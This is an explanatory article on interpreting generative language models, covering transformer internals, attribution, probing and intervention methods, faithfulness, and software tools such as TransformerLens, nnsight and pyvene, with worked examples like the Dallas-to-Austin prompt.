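# Interpretability of generative language models: methods and software tools

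## How a language model produces text and what there is to explain

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained AI model gives the outputs it gives. Generative language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. To explain that text, a researcher can use the input, the numbers the model computes along the way, and the learned weights that govern the computation. Anyone with a copy of the model can look up all of these numbers. Their meaning is harder to find because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

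Given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a capable model continues with "Austin". A person would combine two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. A model might do the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence from its training text, and the output would be identical either way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied this prompt, with "Fact:" in front of it, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and found evidence of both routes operating at once.

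### From the prompt to "Austin"

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. They first split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose each of the eight words in the prompt is one token. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. From then on it works with eight vectors, one per position, and information about their order.

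These vectors pass through a stack of layers. A layer adds something to each vector and leaves the old contents in the sum, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. If $h_{\ell}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}),$$

where $h'_{\ell}$ is the stream once the attention part of the layer has made its addition. (The formula leaves out normalisation steps, which rescale the vectors.) Attention moves information between positions. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately.

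The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query vector from the residual stream at "is", along with a key vector and a value vector for "is" and every earlier position. The dot product of the query with each key, after scaling, gives a score for each position, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream at "is". In an invented example, a head might put a weight of 0.7 on "Dallas", 0.2 on "capital" and 0.1 on everything else. Most of what it adds at "is" would then come from the vector at "Dallas". That vector may represent more than the word itself, since earlier layers may have added information about Texas to it.

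The MLP contains the neurons. Each neuron has an input vector $w^{\text{in}}$, which determines what it responds to, and an output vector $w^{\text{out}}$, which determines what it adds. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole block as a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_u n_u\, w_u^{\text{out}}, \qquad n_u = g(h \cdot w_u^{\text{in}}).$$

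Here $n_u$ is the activation of neuron $u$ and $g$ is a simple nonlinear function, for example one that sets negative numbers to zero. Many newer models use a gated version, SwiGLU, which Shazeer (2020) proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* and which the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families adopted, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). A gated neuron has two input vectors and multiplies their responses:

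$$n_u = \mathrm{Swish}(h \cdot w_u^{\text{gate}})\,(h \cdot w_u^{\text{up}}), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The second factor can be negative even when the gate value is large. A gated neuron can therefore add either a large positive or a large negative multiple of its output vector to the residual stream, and anyone studying the neuron has to look at both cases.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token and combines their outputs. According to Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (2025), DeepSeek V3 has 256 experts in each such layer and 671 billion parameters in total, but each token uses only 9 experts per layer and 37 billion parameters. Neurons inside an expert have the same gated form described above, except that the router's weight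 for the expert scales what they add, as *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains. Raschka finds that recent models are otherwise structurally close to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The exceptions include hybrids that combine attention with recurrent or state-space layers, several of which appear in Raschka's collection of 93 model descriptions, *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* (2026).

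After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final position, "is", and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. The result is one logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "Austin" has a logit of 9, "Texas" 6 and "Houston" 5, and that all other tokens have negligible probability. The three probabilities are then 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

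The final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so the logit for "Austin" is also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues split it into one term for the embedding, one for each attention head and one for each MLP. For the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads each, that makes 157 terms. The terms measure only direct contributions. If a head supplied the information about Texas to a later MLP, and that MLP raised the logit for "Austin", the increase is counted in the MLP's term.

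The software then selects one token, either by always taking the most probable one or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. With the invented numbers above, a random draw would yield "Texas" about one time in twenty. Because the selected token can depend on chance, explanations usually concern the logit or probability of "Austin" rather than the outcome of the draw.

### Each generated token is also an input

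The software now appends "Austin" to the prompt, and the model computes probabilities for the token after it. Generation continues in this way until the model produces a token that marks the end. If $x$ is the prompt and $y = y_1, \dots, y_T$ is the generated text, the probability of the whole text is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens generated before step $t$. If "Austin" has a probability of 0.936 and a full stop after it has a probability of 0.5, the two together have a probability of 0.468.

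A classifier takes an input and returns one answer. In a language model, every generated token is an output at one step and an input at all later ones, which complicates the idea of explaining "the output", as Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*. Suppose the model continues with "Austin, on the Colorado River". When it predicts "Colorado", its input includes both the user's word "Dallas" and its own earlier word "Austin", which is a strong clue. "Dallas" also had an effect, partly by leading to "Austin". Whether the explanation of "Colorado" should name "Austin" or "Dallas" depends on what the person asking wants to know.

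"Austin" is the first token the model generates, so any intermediate step through Texas must happen in the activations, within a single pass through the layers.

### Four questions about one answer

One way to explain why the model wrote "Austin" is to find out which words in the prompt mattered. Attribution methods do this by giving every token a score. The simplest method deletes a token, runs the model again and records how far the probability of "Austin" falls. Others use the gradient, which measures how quickly the logit for "Austin" changes as a token's embedding changes. "Dallas" and "capital" should get high scores. Barez and colleagues caution that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Even correct scores would not show how the model uses "Dallas" to produce "Austin".

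The word "Texas" appears nowhere in the prompt, but the model may identify the state as an intermediate step. Probing tests whether information about the state is present inside the model. A researcher runs the model on many prompts that each name a city, saves the activations from one layer, labels them with the correct state and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on cities it never saw in training, the state is recoverable from that layer.

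To find out which internal parts caused the answer, researchers intervene by changing an activation while the model is running and observing the output. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a group of internal features that they had labelled "Dallas". The "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the corresponding "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features on the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

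To use labels such as "Texas", researchers must first work out what concepts the model's internal parts stand for. Single neurons are a poor guide, since many respond to several unrelated concepts, possibly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers use feature analysis to look for better units, usually directions in activation space, and circuit analysis to trace how those units affect one another. In the Haiku study, the main path ran from "Dallas" to "Texas", and then from "Texas" and "capital" together to "Austin". The method worked in this case, but Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Finding one circuit also doesn't rule out others. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found nearly separate circuits in one model that could each perform the same task.

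### Correlational and causal evidence

Evidence is correlational when it shows that two things go together, and causal when it shows that changing one changes the other. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability papers often describe correlational evidence in causal language. They sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation.

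A successful probe is on the bottom rung. It supports the claim that the state can be decoded from a certain layer, but doesn't show whether later layers use that information. The model might reach "Austin" entirely by the memorised route, with "Texas" present in the activations but having no effect on the answer. Interventions across a set of prompts are on the middle rung. If swapping state features changes the capital that the model names, those features influence the answer on the prompts tested, though they may not be the only mechanism and the effect may not carry over to differently worded prompts. Counterfactual claims about a single case are on the top rung, such as what the model would have written for a particular prompt if one activation had been different. Researchers can test such a claim directly by rerunning the network on the same prompt with that activation changed, but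 the result applies to that one run, and extending it to other inputs takes further assumptions.

Joshi and colleagues cite work that shows the gap between the rungs in practice. A probe predicted a property accurately, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction did not reliably change behaviour.

Attribution and probing can both contribute causal evidence. Deleting a word from the prompt, for example, is an intervention on the input. Barez and colleagues note that a probe can also lead to causal evidence if researchers then alter the activations along the direction it found and test the effect on the output.

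### Faithful and plausible explanations

"Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" is a convincing explanation of the model's answer, but it would be equally convincing if the model had memorised the whole sentence. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the standard terms plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction.

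Confusing the two can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that reads well but has nothing to do with how the model reached that prediction. They also describe a fictional system that highlights words to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights never reflect the model's reasoning. So neither human approval nor better human performance is a test of faithfulness.

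What would be a test is harder to say, because nobody has an independent record of the model's reasoning to compare an explanation with. Researchers rely on indirect checks, and Jacovi and Goldberg trace these to three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar.
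- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. On this assumption, erasing the words that an explanation ranks highest should change the decision.

All three assumptions are open to doubt. The Dallas prompt counts against the first, because a model that recalls the sentence and a model that works out the answer give the same output. It also counts against the third, because "Dallas" and "capital" produce "Austin" only in combination. Checks built on different assumptions can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, reports that their conclusions vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask whether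 the explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and purpose.

### Where the field came from

The methods developed in separate research communities. In the 2010s most work on interpreting neural networks concerned image classifiers, and its main product was the saliency map, a picture that uses gradients to highlight the pixels to which a prediction is most sensitive. Attribution methods for text developed from saliency maps. Language researchers occasionally borrowed these maps, but they were more interested in what networks had learned about grammar. Between about 2016 and 2019 they trained probes to recover syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length from activations. They also argued over whether attention weights explain a prediction and what can be concluded from a successful probe.

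Some saliency maps turned out to be insensitive to the model's parameters, a serious defect in a method meant to explain the model. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?* that Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish a different kind of work from saliency methods. The term first appeared in public in 2020, in a series of articles on circuits in image models. The aim was to work out from the weights what individual neurons compute and how they combine. Several of the researchers involved moved to Anthropic and from 2021 applied the approach to transformers, comparing it to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program.

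When the circuits researchers turned to language models, the field already had its own probes, neuron studies and causal experiments. Saphra and Wiegreffe complain that the newcomers often reinvented its methods and rediscovered its findings. The label "mechanistic" has since spread to much of the older work. In its narrowest technical sense, it applies only to research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, which excludes probing without a supporting intervention. In its broadest sense, it covers all interpretability research.

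## Choosing a method and setting up the software

An interpretability study needs a question that a measurement can answer. "How does the model know the capital of Texas?" is too vague because it doesn't specify the model, the prompts, the output to measure or the result that would count against the hypothesis. A researcher might instead ask whether Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, first identifies the state when asked for the capital of the state that contains a given city. The test could use fifty prompts about different cities. For each prompt, the researcher replaces the model's internal representation of the state with that of another state, and measures how much this changes the logit of the original capital minus the logit of the new one. If the difference barely changes, that is evidence against the hypothesis.

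It also makes sense to check how well the model answers the prompts before looking inside it. Practitioners appear to do this without being told to. In *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Beekman (2026) asked eight practitioners to think aloud while using a prototype toolkit to diagnose problems in summarisation and text simplification. All eight started with ordinary evaluation of the outputs and turned to deeper methods later. They then compared samples, metrics and interpretability results instead of relying on only one of them.

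Three obstacles limited the depth of the participants' analysis. The toolkit gave too little guidance on how to interpret a method's output or act on it, it lacked support for refining an analysis step by step, and unexplained platform limits interrupted their work. With only eight people using one prototype, the study cannot show how common these habits are. More software would not remove the first obstacle, but writing down a question helps because it fixes in advance what each possible result would mean.

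Beekman also distinguishes the facts a task requires from the facts a model has learned. If a model fails on the Dallas prompt, the researcher can ask it directly for the capital of Texas and for the state that contains Dallas. A wrong answer to either question suggests that the model hasn't learned that fact. If both answers are right, the model more likely failed to combine the two facts, which is a reason to look at its activations.

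### Access, model and method

Some services return only text, so the researcher has to estimate the probability of "Austin" by asking many times. If the true probability is 93.6%, as in the invented example earlier, a hundred samples give an estimate with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, which is too imprecise to detect small effects of deleting a word. A service that returns token probabilities gives the probability in one call. As *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) points out, neither kind of service exposes activations or gradients, so a researcher who needs them has to use a model with open weights, which anyone can download.

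The model must be able to do the task and fit on the available hardware. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB and those of a 70-billion-parameter model 140 GB. Beyond that size the engineering becomes much harder. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a model with 530 billion parameters needs about 1 TB of graphics memory spread over several machines.

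These costs affect which models researchers study. In a collection of 184 interpretability papers, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models scoring below 40% on MMLU. Random guessing would score 25% on this multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A small model is a sensible place to start if it does the task reliably, but findings about it may not hold for more capable models.

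Many open models come in a base version, which continues text, and a chat version, which has had further training. The Dallas prompt is an unfinished sentence, so it suits a base model.

The remaining choice is the method. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, compares six families of methods for finding the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. The table below lists its ratings in order of causal strength.

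| Method | Causal strength | Cost | Needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude analysis: rank components by the size of their activations or weights | Correlational | Low | Activations or weights | A large value may have no effect on the output |
| Vocabulary projection: turn an activation into token scores with the unembedding matrix | Correlational | Low | Residual stream, unembedding matrix | Assumes that middle layers represent tokens as the last layer does |
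| Probing: train a classifier on activations | Weak | Medium | Activations, labelled data | The model may not use the information found |
| Gradient detection: estimate the effect of a small change | Moderate | Medium | Gradients, weights | Accurate only for small changes; can fail basic sanity checks |
| Causal attribution: ablate or patch a component and rerun | Strong | High | Activations, weights | Expensive; the edit may create artefacts |
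| Circuit discovery: search for connected components that carry out a task | Strong | High | Activations, gradients, weights | Depends on the prompts and the measure chosen |

Methods differ greatly in how much compute they need. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so ablating every head one at a time takes 1,024 runs for a single prompt. A gradient method scores all the heads approximately with one forward pass and one backward pass. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise screening components with methods that need little compute, then confirming the promising ones with interventions. The screening may discard important components, since gradients can miss effects that appear only when several components change together. Ablating a random sample of the low-ranked components as well gives some idea of how much the screening missed.

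A rating of "strong" describes what a family of methods can support when a researcher applies it in full. For example, many circuit searches rank connections by gradient-based estimates, and Zhang and colleagues treat such a ranking as provisional until interventions on the circuit confirm it.

The simplest adequate method depends on the question. Deleting words is enough to find out whether "Dallas" matters. Vocabulary projection takes minutes and can show whether "Texas" is present halfway through the model. If the projection shows nothing readable, the next step is a probe. Finding out whether the model uses "Texas" requires an intervention.

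Zhang and colleagues also rate methods for changing a model's behaviour. Retraining selected weights gives strong, lasting control with few side effects, but takes a lot of computation. Scaling an activation or adding a vector to it takes little computation and is reversible, with a moderate effect and moderate side effects. These temporary edits are usually enough for an experiment that only tests an explanation.

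### Hooks, caches and edits

Most open models run on PyTorch, a Python library in which a network consists of nested modules, such as a layer and the attention and MLP modules inside it. Researchers can attach a function, called a hook, to any of these modules. Each time the module runs, PyTorch calls the hook with the module's input and output. The hook can store a copy of the output (caching) or return a replacement, which the rest of the network then uses.

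Suppose the researcher has already run the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and saved the residual stream at "is" after one of the middle layers, under the name `donor`. The following code runs the Dallas prompt and puts the Oakland vector in the same place:

```python
def replace(module, inputs, output):
    output[:, -1] = donor
    return output

handle = model.model.layers[16].register_forward_hook(replace)
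logits = model(**dallas_tokens).logits
handle.remove()
```

The index `-1` selects the last token, and `layers[16]` is the seventeenth layer because Python counts from zero. If the top prediction changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the copied vector contained information that determines the answer. That information could be the state or the finished answer, since the edit copies the whole vector. The last line removes the hook, which would otherwise stay attached and alter every later run.

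A hook can also access single neurons. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 at the last token of "The truth is the", and the model's continuation changed from "truth" to "lie".

Caches can outgrow the model. Saving the residual stream after every layer of a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, for a text of 1,000 tokens at two bytes per number, takes

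$$32 \times 4{,}096 \times 1{,}000 \times 2 = 262{,}144{,}000 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 262 MB. A thousand such texts would take 262 GB. If the question concerns only the last token, one text needs 262 kB and a thousand texts fit in 262 MB. Attention weights are worse because there is one for every pair of positions. With 32 heads per layer, storing them as full tables takes about 2 GB for 1,000 tokens and 205 GB for 10,000. It pays to decide which layers and positions matter before running anything.

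### TransformerLens, nnsight, pyvene and plain hooks

Plain hooks need no extra software and leave the model as it is, but module names and output formats differ between models and change over time. For example, the layers are under `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and under `model.layers` in Llama. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers, the library most researchers use to load open models, made Llama and Qwen layers return the activation tensor itself. They had previously returned a tuple, a Python container, with the tensor as its first element. The change broke many interpretability experiments without an error message.

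Older code used `output[0][:, -1]` to take the tensor out of the tuple and then select the last token. If the output is a bare tensor, `output[0]` instead selects the first prompt in the batch, and `[:, -1]` selects the last of the 4,096 dimensions at every token. An edit meant to replace one token's whole vector would then change a single number at each position, and the researcher might conclude that the layer has little effect.

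TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda created after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, was designed to give every model the same layout and the same names. Until version 2 it did this by rebuilding each architecture in its own code. New models arrived slowly as a result, and any departure from the Hugging Face version could introduce a bug. Version 3.0 dropped this approach in April 2026. According to Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, the library now keeps the original model and wraps it in an adapter that supplies the uniform names. It covered 48 architectures and 9,000 models at release, compared with about two dozen model families for version 2.0. Loading a model and caching its activations takes two lines:

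```python
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(prompt)
```

The input to the first layer is then `cache["blocks.0.hook_in"]`, whatever the model's architecture. However, version 3.0 dropped the old options for spreading a model over several graphics cards, and Larson describes the support for hybrid and state-space models as a rough proof of concept. The old loading path, `HookedTransformer`, still works but will be removed in the next major version, so tutorials that use it are out of date.

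The other main library, nnsight, also works on the original model, and on any other PyTorch network. Its current version, 0.8.4, dates from November 2026. The researcher opens a block of code and writes the reads and edits in the order in which the model will reach them. The Oakland edit becomes:

```python
with model.trace("The capital of the state containing Dallas is"):
    model.model.layers[16].output[:, -1] = donor
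    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

Only values marked with `.save()` remain available after the block ends. nnsight keeps each model's original module names. Dumas's add-on, nnterp, gives modules uniform names across models and runs tests whenever it loads a model. The tests check whether outputs have the expected shape, whether attention weights add up to one, and whether an edit changes the output. They caught the Transformers change on the day it came out, although Dumas describes them as sanity checks, not a guarantee.

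Setting `remote=True` in the call to `trace` runs the same nnsight code on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service developed at Northeastern University that gives researchers free access to large open models. The models listed in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* include Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights alone take up about 810 GB at two bytes per parameter. Many users share one loaded copy of a model, and their edits run where the model is hosted, so large activations need not travel over the network. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues on models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, communication added a roughly constant delay, and NDIF was faster than their own cluster for models of about 3 billion parameters or more.

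In pyvene, a library from a group at Stanford (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), the researcher describes an intervention as a configuration that specifies the layer, the positions and the kind of change. An intervention can be fixed or can contain trainable parameters, which suit experiments that search for the part of an activation that carries a concept instead of replacing the whole vector. Like nnsight, pyvene works with any PyTorch model, and it can intervene at chosen steps while the model generates text. Users can save an intervention as a file and share it, which helps others repeat an experiment exactly.

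Speed is a poor reason to choose between these libraries. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that activation patching on a batch of 32 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B took 0.33 to 0.35 seconds in TransformerLens, nnsight, pyvene and baukit (a small collection of hook utilities). TransformerLens took 21 seconds to load the model, while the others took 5 to 6, probably because TransformerLens converted the weights to its own format. Version 3 no longer does this by default, so the gap may have closed.

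Inspecting attention weights slows every library down, because fast attention code never stores the full table of weights. The researcher has to switch to a slower implementation, called "eager", that stores it.

For a first study of a common model, TransformerLens is probably the easiest choice because many tutorials use it. For a model too large to host, nnsight with NDIF is the obvious choice. Some more specialised packages cover a single method. Inseq, Captum and Interpreto are for input attribution, SAELens is for sparse autoencoders, and circuit-tracer is for attribution graphs. Neuronpedia is a website for browsing features that others have found.

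### Common set-up errors

Most set-up errors produce plausible numbers and no error message, so a researcher has to check for them deliberately.

The first check is whether the instrumented model still behaves like the original. Given the same tokens and attention implementation, both should produce the same probabilities, up to rounding. Their logits can differ harmlessly, because the old TransformerLens default shifted all logits at each position by the same amount, which softmax cancels out. The old default also rescaled and centred some of the weights. This changes the activations even when the predictions stay the same, so a probe trained on activations from the old loader can fail on those from the new one. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()`, as described in the TransformerLens migration guide, restores the earlier processing. It is also useful to check that replacing an activation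 with itself changes nothing and that setting a whole layer's output to zero changes the predictions a great deal.

Many models were trained with a special start token at the beginning of every text, and they often produce very large activations at the first position, which also receives a lot of attention from later tokens. If the start token is missing, the first word of the prompt, such as "The", takes over that role. The signs are a token count one lower than expected, an extreme activation on the first word, and somewhat worse predictions. The opposite error, two start tokens, happens when a prompt template already contains one and the tokenizer adds another.

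A chat model's input should follow a template that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Without the right template, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, run on without stopping, or comply with a request it would normally refuse. A study of refusals would then measure the wrong behaviour. The template also changes which position to study. If the Dallas prompt is in the user's turn, the model predicts the first word of its answer at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and that word may well be "The" rather than "Austin".

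Token positions are another source of error. The logits at each position predict the next token, so the score for "Austin" is at the position of "is". Words also don't correspond one-to-one with tokens. In the example in nnsight's documentation, GPT-2 splits the eight words "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" into ten tokens. When prompts of different lengths run together, the software pads the shorter ones. If the padding is on the right, the last position of a short prompt is filler. Layer numbers can also be off by one, because the list of hidden states that Hugging Face models return starts with the embeddings, so its entry 16 is the output of `layers[15]`. Printing every token beside its position number and the model's top prediction exposes most of these mistakes. If the prediction beside "Dallas" looks like a guess at "Dallas" itself, the positions are off by one.

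Low numerical precision hides small effects. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the representable numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so logits of 9.00 and 9.02 round to the same value. The measured effects of an ablation then cluster on a few values or are exactly zero. Rerunning the important comparisons in 32-bit precision removes the problem but takes twice the memory.

Mixture-of-experts models are even more sensitive because a tiny numerical error can make the router choose a different expert. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* gives a standard deviation of about 0.002 for the logit errors, relative to the original model, in half-precision tests of Mixtral, one such model, so an effect of that size in an experiment would not be meaningful.

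### When a company keeps the weights

None of this software can examine the internals of a model whose developer keeps the weights private. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name GPT-4 and Claude as models that NDIF cannot offer. An outside researcher can vary such a model's prompts and record its text, and sometimes its token probabilities, but cannot train probes, take gradients, patch activations or trace circuits. For example, nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the state-swapping experiment that Lindsey and colleagues ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

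For some purposes, researchers can use an open model in place of a closed one. An open model works well for developing a method, for instance to learn how many labelled examples a probe for US states needs. It can also suggest hypotheses about the closed model. If several unrelated open models all identify the state before the capital, a closed model of similar design may well do so too.

Some of these hypotheses lead to predictions about behaviour. A model that first identifies the state should have trouble with "Portland", which could be in Oregon or Maine, and a researcher can test that with text alone. A correct prediction is only weak support, though, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. If only the most capable closed models show a behaviour, there may be no open model to study.

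Developers could narrow the gap without publishing their weights. NDIF runs experiments on its servers and returns only the results a user asks to save. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that a company could technically offer the same service for a private model.

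## Scoring which parts of the input drove an output

Attribution methods score the parts of a prompt by how much each contributed to an output, but they define "contributed" differently. The difference shows even in a function of two inputs, such as $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, which equals 6 at the input (2, 3) and 0 at the reference input (0, 0). Changing only one input from its reference value leaves $f$ at 0, much as "Dallas" and "capital" produce "Austin" only in combination.

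### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

Let $f(x, y) = xy$. The gradient is the rate at which $f$ changes with each input, and at (2, 3) it is (3, 2). Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the corresponding input, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 and 2 × 3 = 6. The scores add up to 12 although $f$ is only 6, because each factor's score equals the whole product.

In a language model the inputs are token embeddings, so every token has hundreds or thousands of gradient entries. The software multiplies each gradient entry by the matching embedding entry and adds up the products, which gives one signed score per token. Some tools instead use the length of the gradient vector, which measures how sensitive the output is to a token but not whether the token raised or lowered it. Either way, scoring all the tokens takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

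Gradients fail where a function is locally flat. If $f = \min(x, 1)$ and $x = 2$, the gradient is zero, yet setting $x$ to zero would lower $f$ from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference input $x^0$ to the real input $x$:

$$A_i = (x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x^0 + \alpha(x - x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

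For sufficiently smooth functions the scores satisfy the completeness identity,

$$\sum_i A_i = f(x) - f(x^0),$$

so they divide up the whole difference between the two outputs.

For the product, the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$, where the gradient is $(3\alpha, 2\alpha)$. The gradient's average over the line is (1.5, 1), so the scores are 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 3 × 1 = 3, which add up to 6.

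Software replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points. Taking the right-hand end of each of ten steps gives $\alpha$ = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.0, which averages 0.55 instead of 0.5. Each score becomes 2 × 3 × 0.55 = 3.3, so the total is 6.6 and the residual is 0.6, or 10% of the true difference. For this function, the residual with $n$ right-hand steps is always $1/n$ of the true difference, so a hundred steps reduce it to 1%. Using the midpoint of each step (0.05, 0.15 and so on) makes each score exactly 3.

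### Occlusion, SHAP and LIME

Perturbation methods change the input and rerun the model, so they need no gradients. The simplest, occlusion, deletes one part at a time and scores it by how much the output drops. These scores can give the parts too much credit in total. If $f$ is the product of two inputs and equals 6, setting either input to zero lowers $f$ to 0, so each input scores 6 and the scores add up to 12. Occlusion can also give too little credit when the input repeats information. If a document states a fact twice, deleting either sentence may leave the output unchanged, in which case both sentences score zero.

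SHAP avoids both problems by using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint gain. It starts from the reference input, adds the parts one by one, and credits each part with the change it causes, averaged over all possible orders. If $x_1$ comes first, it adds 0 and $x_2$ then adds 6. In the other order the credits are reversed, so the averages are 3 and 3. In general, for a set $N$ of $d$ parts,

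$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big],$$

where $f(S)$ is the output with only the parts in $S$ present. There are $2^d$ such sets. Eight words need 256 runs, but thirty words need about a billion, so KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of sets with a weighted linear regression.

LIME also removes random parts and fits a linear model to the results, but it gives more weight to samples that stay close to the original input. With equal weights on all four combinations of the two factors, the fit is

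$$\hat f = -1.5 + 3v_1 + 3v_2,$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if factor $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The weights match the Shapley values, but the prediction for the full input is 4.5 instead of 6. A linear model has no term for an interaction, and the size of such errors indicates how far to trust the scores.

### ContextCite

Assistants often answer from long documents, where running the model once for every sentence is expensive. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, cut this cost by assuming that only a few sentences matter. Their method draws random subsets of the sentences, with every subset equally likely, and removes the rest. It then computes the probability $p$ that the model gives its original answer, and converts it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower bound and so suits linear regression better. Finally it fits a linear model with LASSO, a form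 of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero:

$$\min_{w,b} \sum_{k} \big(g(v_k) - b - w \cdot v_k\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Here $v_k$ records which sentences remained in sample $k$, $g(v_k)$ is the converted probability, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The weights $w_i$ are the attribution scores.

In one example, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Removing random sets of sentences 32 times was enough to estimate how much each sentence affected the answer. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, but LASSO could here because two sentences accounted for most of the answer. The sentences' effects also roughly added up, so a linear model fitted well. Linear models are harder to fit when the language model must combine two sentences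 to answer, because the effects of those sentences don't simply add.

ContextCite looks for the input sentences that led a model to generate a statement, whether or not they support it. If the model misinterprets a sentence, the method should point to that sentence, so a reader can spot the mistake. This also helps find text that an attacker has planted in a document to control the answer.

### Relevance propagation and attention weights

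Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it back through the network as relevance. At each layer, it divides a unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, and keeps the total roughly constant. Transformers complicate this because attention multiplies two computed quantities, the weights and the values. AttnLRP, a 2024 version for transformers, splits the relevance of such a product equally between its factors, so it gives 3 and 3 in the running example. It also has rules for softmax and normalisation. It takes one forward and one backward pass, which is far less computation than Integrated Gradients needs, but each type of layer needs a suitable rule.

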